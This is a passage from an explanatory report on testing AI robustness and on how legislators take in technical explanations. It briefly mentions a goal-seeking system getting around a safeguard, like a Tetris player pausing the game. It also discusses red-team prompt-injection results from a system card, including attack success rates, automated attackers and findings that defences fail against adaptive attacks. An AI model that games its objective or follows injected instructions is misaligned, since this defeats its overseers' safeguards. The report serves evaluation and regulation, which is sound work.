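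The disagreement is about substance as well as terminology. The textbook chapter treats alignment as a problem of writing good requirements and expresses doubt that it is usually a serious concern for the products it covers, though it allows that this could change with much more capable AI. It recommends treating a model as an unreliable part and building safeguards around it. This works well for a sign reader, but it is less reassuring for a system that searches for ways to reach a goal, because such a system may find a way around the safeguard, as the Tetris player found the pause button. Estimates of random error would then not be enough, and engineers would need to analyze the system somewhat as they would analyze an attacker in a threat analysis.

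### Joining the two fields

The National Academies' main finding is that machine learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and need to reconcile them. The Academies' committee, which reviewed the state of knowledge at the end of 2024, found little contact between the fields. It criticised machine learning researchers for seeming ready to enter safety-critical work without examining all the risks.

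Engineers need those researchers to provide models that estimate the uncertainty of each prediction, detect inputs they cannot handle reliably, perform accurately under a known range of disturbances, and allow people to trace an error to its cause. The robot could then slow down near a sign when the estimated uncertainty is high. These estimates must be accurate. If a model assigns 99% confidence to each of a thousand predictions, about ten should be wrong. Engineers adjust the estimates using data that resemble real use, so distribution shift can make the estimates wrong as well as the predictions.

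Researchers need engineers to accept that learned components will never be perfect. Traditional safety engineering tries to remove uncertainty, but a machine with an imperfect camera has to act sensibly despite it, for example by moving closer to get a clearer image. Engineers also have to specify training data much as they would a part, by stating how much they need and how it must vary. And they need a permanent process for finding new situations, collecting examples of them and retraining the model.

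The National Academies' research agenda lists ten gaps. To fill one, the committee wants public data sets divided into scenarios, each rated by how severe the harm could be. Researchers would then train models to keep the risk below a set limit no matter how common each scenario became, which would address the robots' problem with winter sun. The committee also wants ways to detect shortcuts, prove properties of large networks and measure uncertainty in complex predictions. It sees a particular shortage of methods for evaluating complete systems in the settings where people use them.

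It also distinguishes three terms that outsiders tend to confuse. Reliability is good performance in expected conditions, robustness is good performance when conditions depart somewhat from them, and resilience is the ability to perform or recover in conditions that nobody predicted. By these definitions, researchers have mostly studied the reliability of models and largely neglected their resilience. The AI Act uses the terms differently, explaining robustness in terms of resilience.

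For regulators, the National Academies recommend that manufacturers demonstrate a system is sufficiently safe before broad use, instead of leaving investigators to find out after accidents. They also want an independent body to collect reports of crashes and near misses, as in aviation. The first recommendation is hard to reconcile with one of their findings, that some assumptions behind learned components can't be checked before deployment. For example, nobody can confirm in advance that the new objects in a test resemble those the robot will meet. The recommendation and the finding are compatible only if "sufficiently safe" allows for a limited first release, close monitoring and the power to withdraw the machines.

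### Newer standards

Standards bodies have started to fill some of these gaps. In December 2024, ISO published a specification for cars, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). It has chapters on building a safety argument for an AI system, analysing the safety of data sets, and measures during operation, which include retraining a model and approving it again. Under such a standard, the manufacturer has to keep revising its safety case.

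For other industries, the ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) describes three ways to combine AI with safety functions. The AI can be part of the safety function, conventional equipment can guard a machine that AI controls, or engineers can use AI to design the safety function. This distinction is useful in a contract because a robot that can stop based on its map, regardless of the model's output, needs a different safety argument from one that relies on the model to stop.

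A series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to build on that report. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series' scope includes how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system, which should bring hazard and threat analysis closer together. The series was still in preparation in spring 2026, when the comment period on a draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a collection of worked examples, closed on 11 April. ISO also marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025, so a buyer who requires a supplier to follow that standard should name the edition in the contract.

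## What does a robustness test result tell a regulator?

Manufacturers that follow safety standards have to test their products, but a regulator may see only one or two percentages from each test. Testers usually measure robustness by comparing a product's performance on ordinary inputs with its performance on altered or unfamiliar ones. Researchers often subtract the second accuracy from the first, as Nolte and colleagues describe, and treat a smaller gap as better robustness. This method is simple, but a worse product can have the smaller gap and so look better.

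### A small drop from a low start

Suppose a rail regulator is comparing two programs that check photographs of track for cracks. Testers give each program 1,000 photographs taken in dry weather and 1,000 taken in rain.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in dry weather | 95% | 80% |
| Accuracy in rain | 85% | 78% |
| Drop | 10 points | 2 points |
| Wrong answers per 1,000 photographs in rain | 150 | 220 |

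A makes fewer mistakes than B in both dry weather and rain, but B's maker can truthfully advertise a smaller drop in accuracy, because B loses much less in rain. A small drop doesn't show that a program is accurate, since one that guessed at random for every photograph would have no drop.

The accuracy in rain can also mislead if a vendor reports it alone. Model A's error rate triples in the rain, from 5% to 15%, so a railway that had hired just enough staff to handle the dry-weather errors would have too few for the rain. A might also get much worse in heavier rain, which neither measurement covers. The regulator needs both accuracies for each model, and can calculate the drop from them.

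Researchers have a good reason to look at more than the level. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give a similar example, in which one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. They call the first more robust, although it is slightly less accurate after the change. They wanted to know which training techniques make image models more robust, and models with higher ordinary accuracy tend to do better under a change anyway. So they used 78 ordinary models to work out what accuracy to expect under the change, and measured how far a model exceeds it:

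effective robustness = accuracy under the change − accuracy expected from the model's ordinary accuracy

Suppose crack-finding models that score 80% in dry weather typically score 70% in rain, and those that score 95% in dry weather typically score 86% in rain. B, which scores 80% in dry weather, scores 78% in rain. That is 8 points above the typical score, so its effective robustness is 8 points. A scores 95% in dry weather and 85% in rain, so its effective robustness is −1 point. B's developers may have found a technique worth studying, but A is still more accurate in both dry weather and rain.

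A technique can raise effective robustness while making a model less accurate under the change. Taori and colleagues tested models trained to resist altered pixels on sets of neighbouring video frames that people can barely tell apart. On one video collection, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but for one common model design, accuracy on the hardest frames was on average 8.5 points lower than without this training. A vendor who claims that a training method "improves robustness" should also report the accuracy of the same model without it.

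### Choosing what to count and what to change

Accuracy may also be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 photographs in each set show a cracked rail.

| | A, dry | A, rain | B, dry | B, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracks found, out of 100 | 95 | 50 | 80 | 78 |
| Sound rails cleared, out of 900 | 855 | 800 | 720 | 702 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 85% | 80% | 78% |

The accuracies are the same as before, but in the rain A misses half the cracks and raises 100 false alarms, while B misses only 22 cracks and raises 198 false alarms. A's accuracy stays fairly high despite the missed cracks because most photographs show sound rails. A's maker will want to publish accuracy, and B's maker the share of cracks found. A false alarm leads to an inspection, but a missed crack can derail a train, so the regulator may well prefer B after all.

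The choice of changes can also make a product look better than it is. Suppose A's maker tests ten changes. Nine of them, such as a slight blur, leave accuracy at 95%, and the tenth, rain, reduces it to 85%. The average is 94%, so the maker can report that A loses an average of one percentage point across ten conditions. The regulator should ask for each result separately and check whether the tests include the conditions that the railway expects.

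Adding rain to old photographs with software is easier than waiting for bad weather. Taori and colleagues compared artificial changes, including simulated fog and snow, with differences between real collections of photographs. They tested 204 image models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes was at best a weak predictor of robustness to real ones. Training on larger and more varied collections was the only technique that helped with several kinds of real change, and it didn't always work. These results are from 2020, so newer models may behave differently. But a vendor who has tested only simulated rain should have to show that the results carry over to real rain.

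### The best attack so far

The result of an attack test depends on the testers' skill at finding the model's weak points as well as on the model itself. If a model classifies 70% of images correctly under their attack, a better attack with the same limits on changing the images might reduce that to 30%. The 70% is therefore an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the best possible attack.

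*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the language model defences it examined failed against attacks adapted to them, though many had been reported as nearly unbeatable.

A mathematical certificate gives assurance against every attack within a stated limit, including those nobody has thought of. In the earlier medical example, the model had 10,000 inputs with weights of +0.01 or −0.01. A total above zero meant disease, and one patient's total was −0.5.

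Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most 0.004. Each change can move the total by at most 0.004 × 0.01, or 0.00004, so all 10,000 together can move it by at most 0.4. The total can't rise above −0.1, so no attack within this limit can change the answer. If the limit is 0.01 instead, the earlier attack succeeds. Proofs for real neural networks provide the same kind of guarantee.

An attack test and a certificate can also be used together to set upper and lower limits on a model's robustness. Suppose a model still classifies 700 of 1,000 images correctly after the best known attack, and researchers can prove that no permitted change would make it wrong on 400 of those 700. The number of images it would classify correctly under every permitted change is between 400 and 700. The number is below 700 if a better attack exists. It may be above 400, because the model may be robust on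 some images for which the researchers could not find a proof.

Vendors may describe a certified model as "provably robust" without mentioning the limit on the input changes its certificate covers. A certificate for changes of up to 0.004 gives no guarantee against larger changes, and it may not cover a rotated image or a sticker. An answer certified as stable can also be wrong, so a patient classified as healthy might be ill. Regulators of language models will mostly have to rely on attack tests, because there is no obvious limit to set on changes to a chatbot's input.

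### One per cent, a hundred times

An attack that succeeds only 1% of the time still has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Each attempt has a 0.99 chance of failing, so the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99 raised to the 100th power, or about 37%.

| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 200 | 87% |
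| 500 | 99% |

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, a system that locks an attacker out after five failures keeps the attacker's overall chance of success below 5%. The same model could be easy to break without a lockout, so the regulator should ask what limits the number of attempts.

Real attempts often aren't independent, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 86% after ten attempts, but it was 78.6% after 200. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, so a buyer can't apply a result from one setting to another.

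The calculation is still a useful warning, but it can't replace a measurement. A regulator should ask how often attackers succeeded at least once within the number of attempts they could realistically make.

### Reading a system card

AI developers publish many of their test results in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is over 200 pages long. It includes this result for prompt injection against Fable 5.1 in coding tasks:

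| Prompt injection probes | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| On | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |

An attempt succeeded if the model followed the hidden instruction. The result applies only to coding. In a similar test where Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen with the probes off, 0.07% of attempts succeeded.

The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 in total. The two columns measure different things. With the probes off, fewer than one attempt in ten succeeded, but the attacker got through at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios.

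The probes are software that inspects material before the model acts on it, so the second row describes a more complete system than the first. A company that buys access to the model should check whether its product includes the probes. The table doesn't show how often they interrupt harmless work, which the company would need to know before deciding whether to use them.

The table also misleadingly lists the 9.26% under Fable 5.1, when it is mostly a result for an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5.1 when a filter detects a risky cybersecurity request. In the test with the probes off, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests it handled and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. The result is still relevant to users, because the same filter switches them to Opus 4.8, though this may happen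 much less often in ordinary work.

The 369 unsuccessful requests are not strong evidence that Fable 5.1 is safe without the filter. The filter had already diverted the requests it flagged as risky, so the rest may have been easier to handle.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, built and ran the automated attacker, and Anthropic published the results. Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios, which gave it an advantage that real attackers usually lack. But Gray Swan trained it against earlier Claude models and did not adapt it to Fable 5.1, which made the test easier for the new model.

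Gray Swan then tried a stronger attacker, which it had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. These are the success rates for three Claude models that reason before they answer:

| Model | Earlier attacker, probes off | Stronger attacker, probes off | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

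Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker and much less safe against the stronger one. With the probes on, Fable 5.1 had the lowest attack success rate of the three, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker a useful stress test and not a realistic estimate of everyday risk. That is reasonable, but it means these tables don't give the regulator an estimate of everyday risk.

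Comparing cards from different months is also risky. In July, Anthropic reported that Gray Swan's Shade attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 and in 13 of 40 scenarios. The September figures for the earlier attacker were 2.68% and 27 of 40. The model had not necessarily become weaker, because the September tests included the switch to Opus 4.8, which answered 57% of the requests to Opus 5. Sonnet 5, which never switched, had almost the same result in both cards. The September card also corrects an error in how Gray Swan had labelled some earlier tests, which is another reason to use the latest version of a result.

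### The number in the headline

The summary of the September card omits the results of the stronger attacker. It instead mentions an external benchmark on which Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model so far. On that benchmark, attackers had a 1.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. Gray Swan built it from 1,804 attacks that had worked well across several models. A fixed list of attacks can't adapt to a new product, and Anthropic warns that such lists "can provide a false sense of security".

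News coverage is even more likely to leave out a test's conditions. The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is based on a test in which no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Anthropic ran that test in its own software with its strongest safeguards on. Without those safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded when the model reasoned before answering, and attackers got through in 11 scenarios. Blocking every attack is a good result for the protected product, but it doesn't show that the model would be safe in another company's browser.

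Independent testing can help regulators compare models. In December 2026, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that Gray Swan had launched a public tracker covering 17 benchmarks. Prompt injection attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings. But it also tests models for Anthropic and has developed benchmarks with Nvidia, so a regulator should ask about its commercial relationships. The tracker also covers Fable 5.2, a newer version than the one in the September card, and a buyer should check that the version tested is the one being sold.

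### From legal duties to tests

Even a well-run test doesn't show whether a product is legal, because Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no pass mark. Two groups of researchers have tried to connect the Act's duties to things somebody can check.

Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, translated the Act into technical requirements for large language models, matched those requirements to existing benchmarks, and tested 12 models on them. Smaller models generally scored poorly on robustness and safety. The researchers found some benchmarks, such as those for privacy, too simple to give conclusive results. They could not turn every duty into a score. For example, they had neither suitable tools for measuring "appropriate" explainability nor a legal statement of how much is enough.

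The 2024 scores are out of date, but the approach is still useful because it makes developers' claims easier to compare. The framework combines duties for high-risk systems with duties for general-purpose models, and labels each duty so that users can select the ones that apply to them. A high score could mislead a regulator who treated it as proof of compliance, and Guldimann and colleagues state that their framework is not an official compliance tool.

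*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) covers more than language models. It divides the Act's duties for high-risk systems into 11 groups and lists ways to check each one. Some checks test how a system behaves, while others are controls, such as making sure a person can take over after a failure. Each check applies to one or more of four targets: the data, the model, the company's processes and the final product.

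The list for robustness and safety has seven checks, five of which are tests. The rail regulator could use it to find out whether the maker of model A watches for changes in its photographs, tries extreme cases and has a backup. But several of the tests only establish whether the company has done something. The only entry on resistance to attacks is to examine whether anyone has carried out adversarial testing, so a company could satisfy it even if every attack in the test succeeded.

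| | COMPL-AI | Mapping by Buscemi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Large language models | High-risk AI systems of any kind |
| What it produces | Benchmark scores | A list of tests and controls |
| What a regulator still has to decide | Whether the score is good enough and applies to the whole product | How to run each test and what result is good enough |

The mapping is more useful for planning an inspection, and COMPL-AI for comparing models. Both place resistance to attacks under robustness, whereas Article 15 places it under cybersecurity, so a regulator who uses either will need to assign the results to the right paragraph of the Article.

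Regulators and vendors also need to use the same names for attacks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides these in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy it updated in 2025. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attacker acts, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Nolte and colleagues used an earlier edition to explain the attacks in Article 15. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input to a finished model, so a vendor who reports good results against evasion hasn't shown that the model resists attacks that poison its training data. The taxonomy makes that gap easier to notice, but it doesn't contain a test or a pass mark either.

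### Questions for any robustness claim

A regulator doesn't need to repeat a test to find its weak points. She can ask for the original counts, a description of the product as tested, and answers to these questions:

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| How well did the product perform before and after the change? | Model B lost only two points of accuracy but made more mistakes than A. |
| How many of the most serious cases did it miss? | Model A was 85% accurate in the rain but missed half the cracks. |
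| What was the result for each change? | Nine mild changes reduced A's average loss from ten points to one. |
| Did the testers use real conditions or simulated ones? | Image models that coped with artificial changes often did not cope with real ones. |
| Did the testers adapt their attack to this product, and what happened when they tried a stronger one? | The success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% with a stronger attacker. |
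| If the vendor offers a guarantee, which changes does it cover? | The certificate for changes of 0.004 gave no protection against changes of 0.01. |
| How many attempts did the attacker get, and in how many scenarios did at least one succeed? | A 1% success rate gives about a 63% chance of success in 100 independent attempts. |
| Which models and safeguards were running, and will customers get the same ones? | Opus 4.8 answered most of the requests in a test labelled Fable 5.1. |
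| Who ran the test, who paid for it, and who chose which results to publish? | Anthropic's summary mentioned a favourable benchmark but not the stronger attacker. |
| Have the product or the test changed since the last result? | Opus 5's rate rose almost fivefold between two cards, probably because the test setup changed. |
| Which legal duty does the result support, and who decided that it was good enough? | COMPL-AI produces scores without a legal pass mark, and a checklist can record that a test took place without requiring a good result. |

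## What is known about how policymakers take in technical explanations?

A regulator will ask a vendor for the counts behind a percentage only if she knows why the percentage isn't enough. Suppose a researcher emails a state legislator one page about the two programs that look for cracked rails. If the legislator opens the page, it has caught her attention. If she can explain afterwards why the program with the smaller drop in accuracy made more mistakes, she has understood it. If she then amends a bill to require vendors to publish accuracy before and after a change, the page has affected a decision.

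Each of these can happen without the others. A legislator may open the page and misread it, or understand it and vote with her party anyway. She can also make a decision without understanding it. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) recounts that in 1971 the Texas House of Representatives unanimously honoured Albert DeSalvo, the Boston Strangler, for his "unconventional techniques involving population control". The member who proposed the resolution meant it as a prank.

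### An experiment with 7,300 emails

Attention is the easiest of the three to measure because software can count clicks. The largest experiment on AI policy comes from Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*. In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices and invite each legislator to a webinar about AI that December. They registered their study plan in advance and randomly assigned each office one of six emails.

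The six emails combined three kinds of content with two ways of framing AI. Some offices got a narrative, such as one about growing competition between the US and China, or about how police wrongly arrested Robert Williams because of facial recognition. Others got neutral expert information with a fact sheet. The control group got only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Within each group, some emails emphasised economic and technological competition, and the rest social and ethical questions.

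Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked through to the material, clicked to register for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control group, engagement was 28% higher with expert information and 34% higher with a narrative. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had engaged with the background email (an invented figure), about 128 would have engaged with the expert information and 134 with the narrative. Schiff and Schiff conclude only that narratives worked as well as expert information. The choice between economic and ethical framing made no difference either. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states with less experience of AI policy.

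Random assignment and the large sample make this good evidence about engagement, but the experiment did not measure comprehension. An office would count as engaged even if an assistant clicked on the fact sheet and closed it seconds later. In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Schiff and Schiff call narratives "just as persuasive" as expert information and suggest that stories help legislators learn about an issue quickly. The click data don't support either claim, because they don't measure what anyone learned or whether anyone changed their mind.

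Other email experiments suggest that the effect of a story depends on whose story it is. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes five randomised trials at Penn State University, each with 5,946 to 11,212 emails about substance use. Policymakers clicked on a fact sheet more often when the sender wrote about their own experience or their reasons for studying the subject. When the sender told somebody else's story, policymakers opened the email, clicked and replied less often.

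The narrative emails about AI also told somebody else's story, that of Robert Williams's arrest, yet they did well. The difference from the Penn State results may come from the subject, or from the sender being an organisation. The Penn State results still suggest that an engineer may hold a legislator's attention better by describing how her own model failed than by repeating the famous stop sign story.

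Statistics can attract attention too. In an experiment summarised in Poliscidata's *Why Politicians Click*, Roman Senninger and Henrik Seeberg offered tailored reports to more than 6,000 political candidates in Denmark. Reports on statistics and public opinion drew the most interest, ahead of those on news stories or rival parties. Penn State's *Advancing the relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* describes a separate series of four trials, in which the most reliable ways to raise engagement were to put the legislator's name or district in the subject line and to choose recipients by their committees. Neither tactic changes the explanation, so a researcher who selects emails only by clicks may improve the subject lines without improving the explanations.

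### Whether legislators learn

Measuring understanding requires asking people what they believe before and after an explanation, or comparing those who received it with those who didn't. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (2025) did this for the cost of policy proposals, and compared legislators with a large sample of the public. Legislators held inaccurate and biased beliefs about costs, but their beliefs became more accurate after they received expert research. Their positions on the proposals also came to match their beliefs about the costs more closely. They largely resembled the public in what they knew and how well they learned.

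However, legislators did seem to have accurate beliefs by the time they voted on bills. The paper attributes this to the legislature's institutions and procedures, since legislators hadn't shown any special knowledge or skill at learning.

This is encouraging for anyone who has to explain machine learning, but the cost of a bill is much simpler than the robustness of a model. A cost of $200,000 a year is one number on a familiar scale. To interpret a model's 85% accuracy in the rain, a legislator also has to know what else happened to its performance and whether the test resembled real use. She may remember the 85% correctly and still choose the wrong program. The experiment on fiscal research shows that legislators can correct a mistaken belief, but not that they can take in a claim with several conditions attached.

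Because policymakers resemble the public in this respect, researchers can test a draft explanation on ordinary readers, who are much easier to recruit than legislators. *AI-Voyager* (2026) shows one way to run such a test, though it covered legislation, not robustness. Its 24 lay participants explored two state bills with the help of an AI program, and most then answered questions about the bills aloud. Thirteen of the 24 had some college education and one had a high school education or less. A similar test of the rail example could ask people which program would miss more cracks in the rain. Someone who had only learned to repeat "robustness means a small drop" would get the answer wrong.

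Experienced professionals can still misunderstand a technical problem. Security specialists who knew how to protect databases mistook prompt injection for a problem they had already solved. *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2026) gives two examples of lawyers having similar trouble with invented citations. In 2023, lawyers who had filed fictitious cases said they had not believed the technology could make them up. In January 2026, other lawyers said they had checked the first citations, found them accurate and assumed the rest were too.

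These look like two different mistakes. The first lawyers didn't know that this failure existed. The second group checked for errors, but wrongly took a few correct answers as proof that the rest were correct. A warning that "AI can invent cases" would have helped the first group, while the second needed to know that one correct citation is little evidence that the next is correct. A database that Wagstaff cites had recorded 891 legal decisions mentioning problems with generative AI by early 2026. It counts cases that came to light in court, so it can't show how common either misunderstanding is among lawyers.

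### One page and fifteen minutes

Zelizer's experiment is the best evidence here that an explanation can change what legislators do. In 2015 he worked as an unpaid intern for a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs in an unnamed southern US state. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and explained four of them, chosen at random, to each of 76 legislators. Every legislator he approached agreed to a meeting, and he briefed all but two in person.

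In *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), a Niskanen Center podcast, Zelizer describes the briefings as a report of about one page and about 15 minutes of conversation covering the four bills. A sample report concerns a university scholarship that students lost after taking a certain number of courses. Military training courses counted towards the limit, so students who took them could lose up to two semesters of funding. The report gives the current law, the problem, the proposed change and its cost of more than $200,000 a year.

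Zelizer then checked which bills each legislator cosponsored, meaning that they publicly added their name in support.

| | Not briefed on the bill | Briefed on the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of one legislator and one bill | 912 | 304 |
| Legislator cosponsored the bill | 74 | 41 |
| Share | 8.1% | 13.5% |

Briefings added roughly one cosponsor for every 20 legislators briefed on a bill. The published article, *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018), reports a 60% increase over the usual rate.

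The content of the briefings seems to have mattered, beyond reminding busy legislators that the bills existed. One bill had drafting flaws, so Zelizer's briefing on it was critical, and legislators who heard the briefing were less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it. A simple reminder should have raised support. This is only one bill, though, and Zelizer didn't test what legislators remembered, so they may have followed the tone of a source they trusted without absorbing the details.

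He also found that information widened disagreement. Legislators already inclined to support a bill became more likely to do so, while those unlikely to support it remained unconvinced. Someone explaining a model's weaknesses to a divided committee shouldn't expect its members to end up closer together.

The results may not carry over well to AI. The bills were popular and mostly uncontroversial. The state had 579 registered lobbyists, but none represented veterans, so nobody was paid to contradict Zelizer's briefing. A researcher who tells a committee that a product fails in the rain may be speaking to legislators who have already heard from the vendor. Zelizer warns against assuming that explanations spread as easily on contested issues.

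That warning concerns a second finding. Legislators in this state shared offices in pairs, and when Zelizer repeated the experiment in 2016, he also measured how briefing one legislator affected their officemate. Pooling the two years, he estimated that the effect on the officemate was about 60% as large as the effect on the legislator who was briefed. By that estimate, for every five legislators persuaded by a briefing, about three more were persuaded because of an officemate.

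Members of the US Congress also seem to follow informed colleagues. Christian Fong, a political scientist interviewed on the same podcast, studied members who joined a committee mid-session. Colleagues who regularly cosponsored a new committee member's bills voted with that member on the committee's subjects about four more times over the session. They already agreed 73% of the time, so agreement had little room to rise.

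This means that some of the audience for a technical explanation may hear it second-hand. "The software is 95% accurate on dry track, and nobody has tested it in snow" could easily become "the software is 95% accurate" when someone repeats it. Neither Zelizer nor Fong measured how much of the original information was passed on, but a condition stated only in a footnote is unlikely to be repeated.

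### A researcher in a senator's office

Many US lawmakers get technical advice from their own staff, and some get it from scientists on temporary fellowships. One such fellow, Kiri Wagstaff, had spent nearly two decades at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where she worked on machine learning for space exploration. In August 2023 she joined an American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) programme that brought six AI specialists to Washington at short notice. She advised Senator Mark Kelly until 2024.

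She did technical analysis of proposed laws, met with companies and federal agencies, and trained the senator's staff to use AI. She also developed ideas for new laws. One became a bill for a national campaign to teach consumers what AI can and can't do. Kelly, a Democrat, introduced it with Mike Rounds, a Republican, in July 2024. Senators reintroduced it in May 2025, combined with another bill on AI education.

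Wagstaff describes Congress as "hungry for technical expertise" and reports 36 AAAS congressional fellows for about 90 openings, so the programme filled fewer than half of them. The shortage may be less severe than this suggests, because offices can hire experts in other ways. But an office without a technical adviser has nobody to ask when a vendor calls a product "provably robust", and staff can't ask follow-up questions of a written explainer, even a good one.

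She advises scientists to write a one-page policy brief and, ideally, to deliver it in person. Zelizer tested almost exactly this in an experiment and found that it can change a legislator's position, which gives her advice some experimental support. However, he compared a briefing with no briefing, so his results can't separate the effect of the brief's length from the effect of the visit.

Wagstaff also encourages people to answer official requests for comment. The White House received more than 10,000 comments on its AI Action Plan and 350 on its plan for AI research and development. A researcher's specific comment about testing would probably have a better chance of being read among the 350.

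Permanent institutions may matter as much as individual advisers, and one good briefing may not replace a body that legislators can consult for years. Before Zelizer's experiment, the state he studied had abolished a joint committee on veterans' affairs. The share of veterans' bills that a typical House member cosponsored then fell from 12.5% to 4.7%. Zelizer considers it plausible that members had relied on the committee for information, but other changes at the time could have contributed to the drop.

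### What party loyalty changes

Policymakers also weigh explanations of AI against their political commitments. In December 2021, after the email experiment, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey, which they reported in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026). Only 129 (about 2%) replied, and they may well have been more interested in AI than their colleagues. Their answers also predate ChatGPT.

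| Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support legislation on privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% |

Republicans and Democrats largely agreed that AI carried risks but disagreed about what government should do. Republicans also ranked private companies much higher as a source of advice than Democrats did. But both parties, on average, ranked academics second among seven sources of advice on ethical and social questions, and third on security and competitiveness.

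Jacobson and colleagues also studied how states passed particular laws. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial. The first version required proof that such tools were free from bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem, and others questioned whether anyone could prove that a tool was unbiased. Supporters dropped the requirement and argued for transparency instead, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. The law gave the public the right to inspect documents about the tools, but it did not require anyone to show that the tools worked equally well for everyone.

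Someone explaining distribution shift could face the same choice. A model may perform worse for a group that was rare in its training data, and a speaker can call this a problem of racial bias or of unrepresentative data. The second description may divide a committee less, but it is misleading if the speaker uses it to avoid saying which group gets worse results.

Jacobson and colleagues suggest that keeping a problem vague may help a first law pass but can make it harder to carry out. For example, legislators can all vote for "robust AI" while each has a different test in mind. After the vote, someone still has to decide which kinds of performance must hold up under which changes, and Europe's experience with Article 15 suggests that this can take years.

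Academic witnesses may sometimes help to keep an issue from splitting along party lines. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on AI in insurance passed on a party-line vote after hearings with no academic witnesses. A 2022 bill on facial recognition won more Republican support, and all six academics who testified favoured it. But ten insurance associations opposed the first bill or sought radical changes to it, while only two witnesses opposed the second, so the difference in Republican support can't be attributed to the academics alone. Jacobson and colleagues think the parties now have less room to agree, as lobbying has become better organised and proposals more demanding.

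A clear explanation may matter less to policymakers than what voters want. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that state legislators' attention follows their constituents and national politicians, and especially politically engaged party supporters in their states.

### What a story can't tell

In the email experiments, a story got at least as much attention as a fact sheet, and stories are easier to remember and repeat. Stories can also change beliefs far more than facts do. Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023), in *The narrative of policy change*, tested this on about 6,000 members of the public. Reading about a new US climate law barely strengthened people's belief that government responds to citizens (by 0.07 standard deviations). A short film about climate campaigners strengthened it by 0.5 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would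 move a person from the middle of the group to ahead of about 69% of it.

The film was fiction, so its effect shows that a story can be convincing however little evidence it contains. That may be useful to a campaigner, but a made-up account of an out-of-control robot could persuade people just as well.

Stories don't always persuade, either. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) found that letters about climate change had no significant effect on 1,654 parents' support for climate policies or on their donations, compared with a factual report. Experiments on metaphors for AI have also found only limited effects on opinion. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that narratives about childcare could reduce state legislators' support for the policies the narratives were meant to promote. In related work, the team had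 found that a narrative about fairness increased support among the public.

That result is a reason for caution when testing explanations on ordinary readers. Legislators may learn a fact much as other people do but react differently to an appeal, because they also have to consider costs, trade-offs and the politics of a vote. Testing on the public is therefore a more reliable way to find out whether an explanation is clear than to predict whether it will win support.

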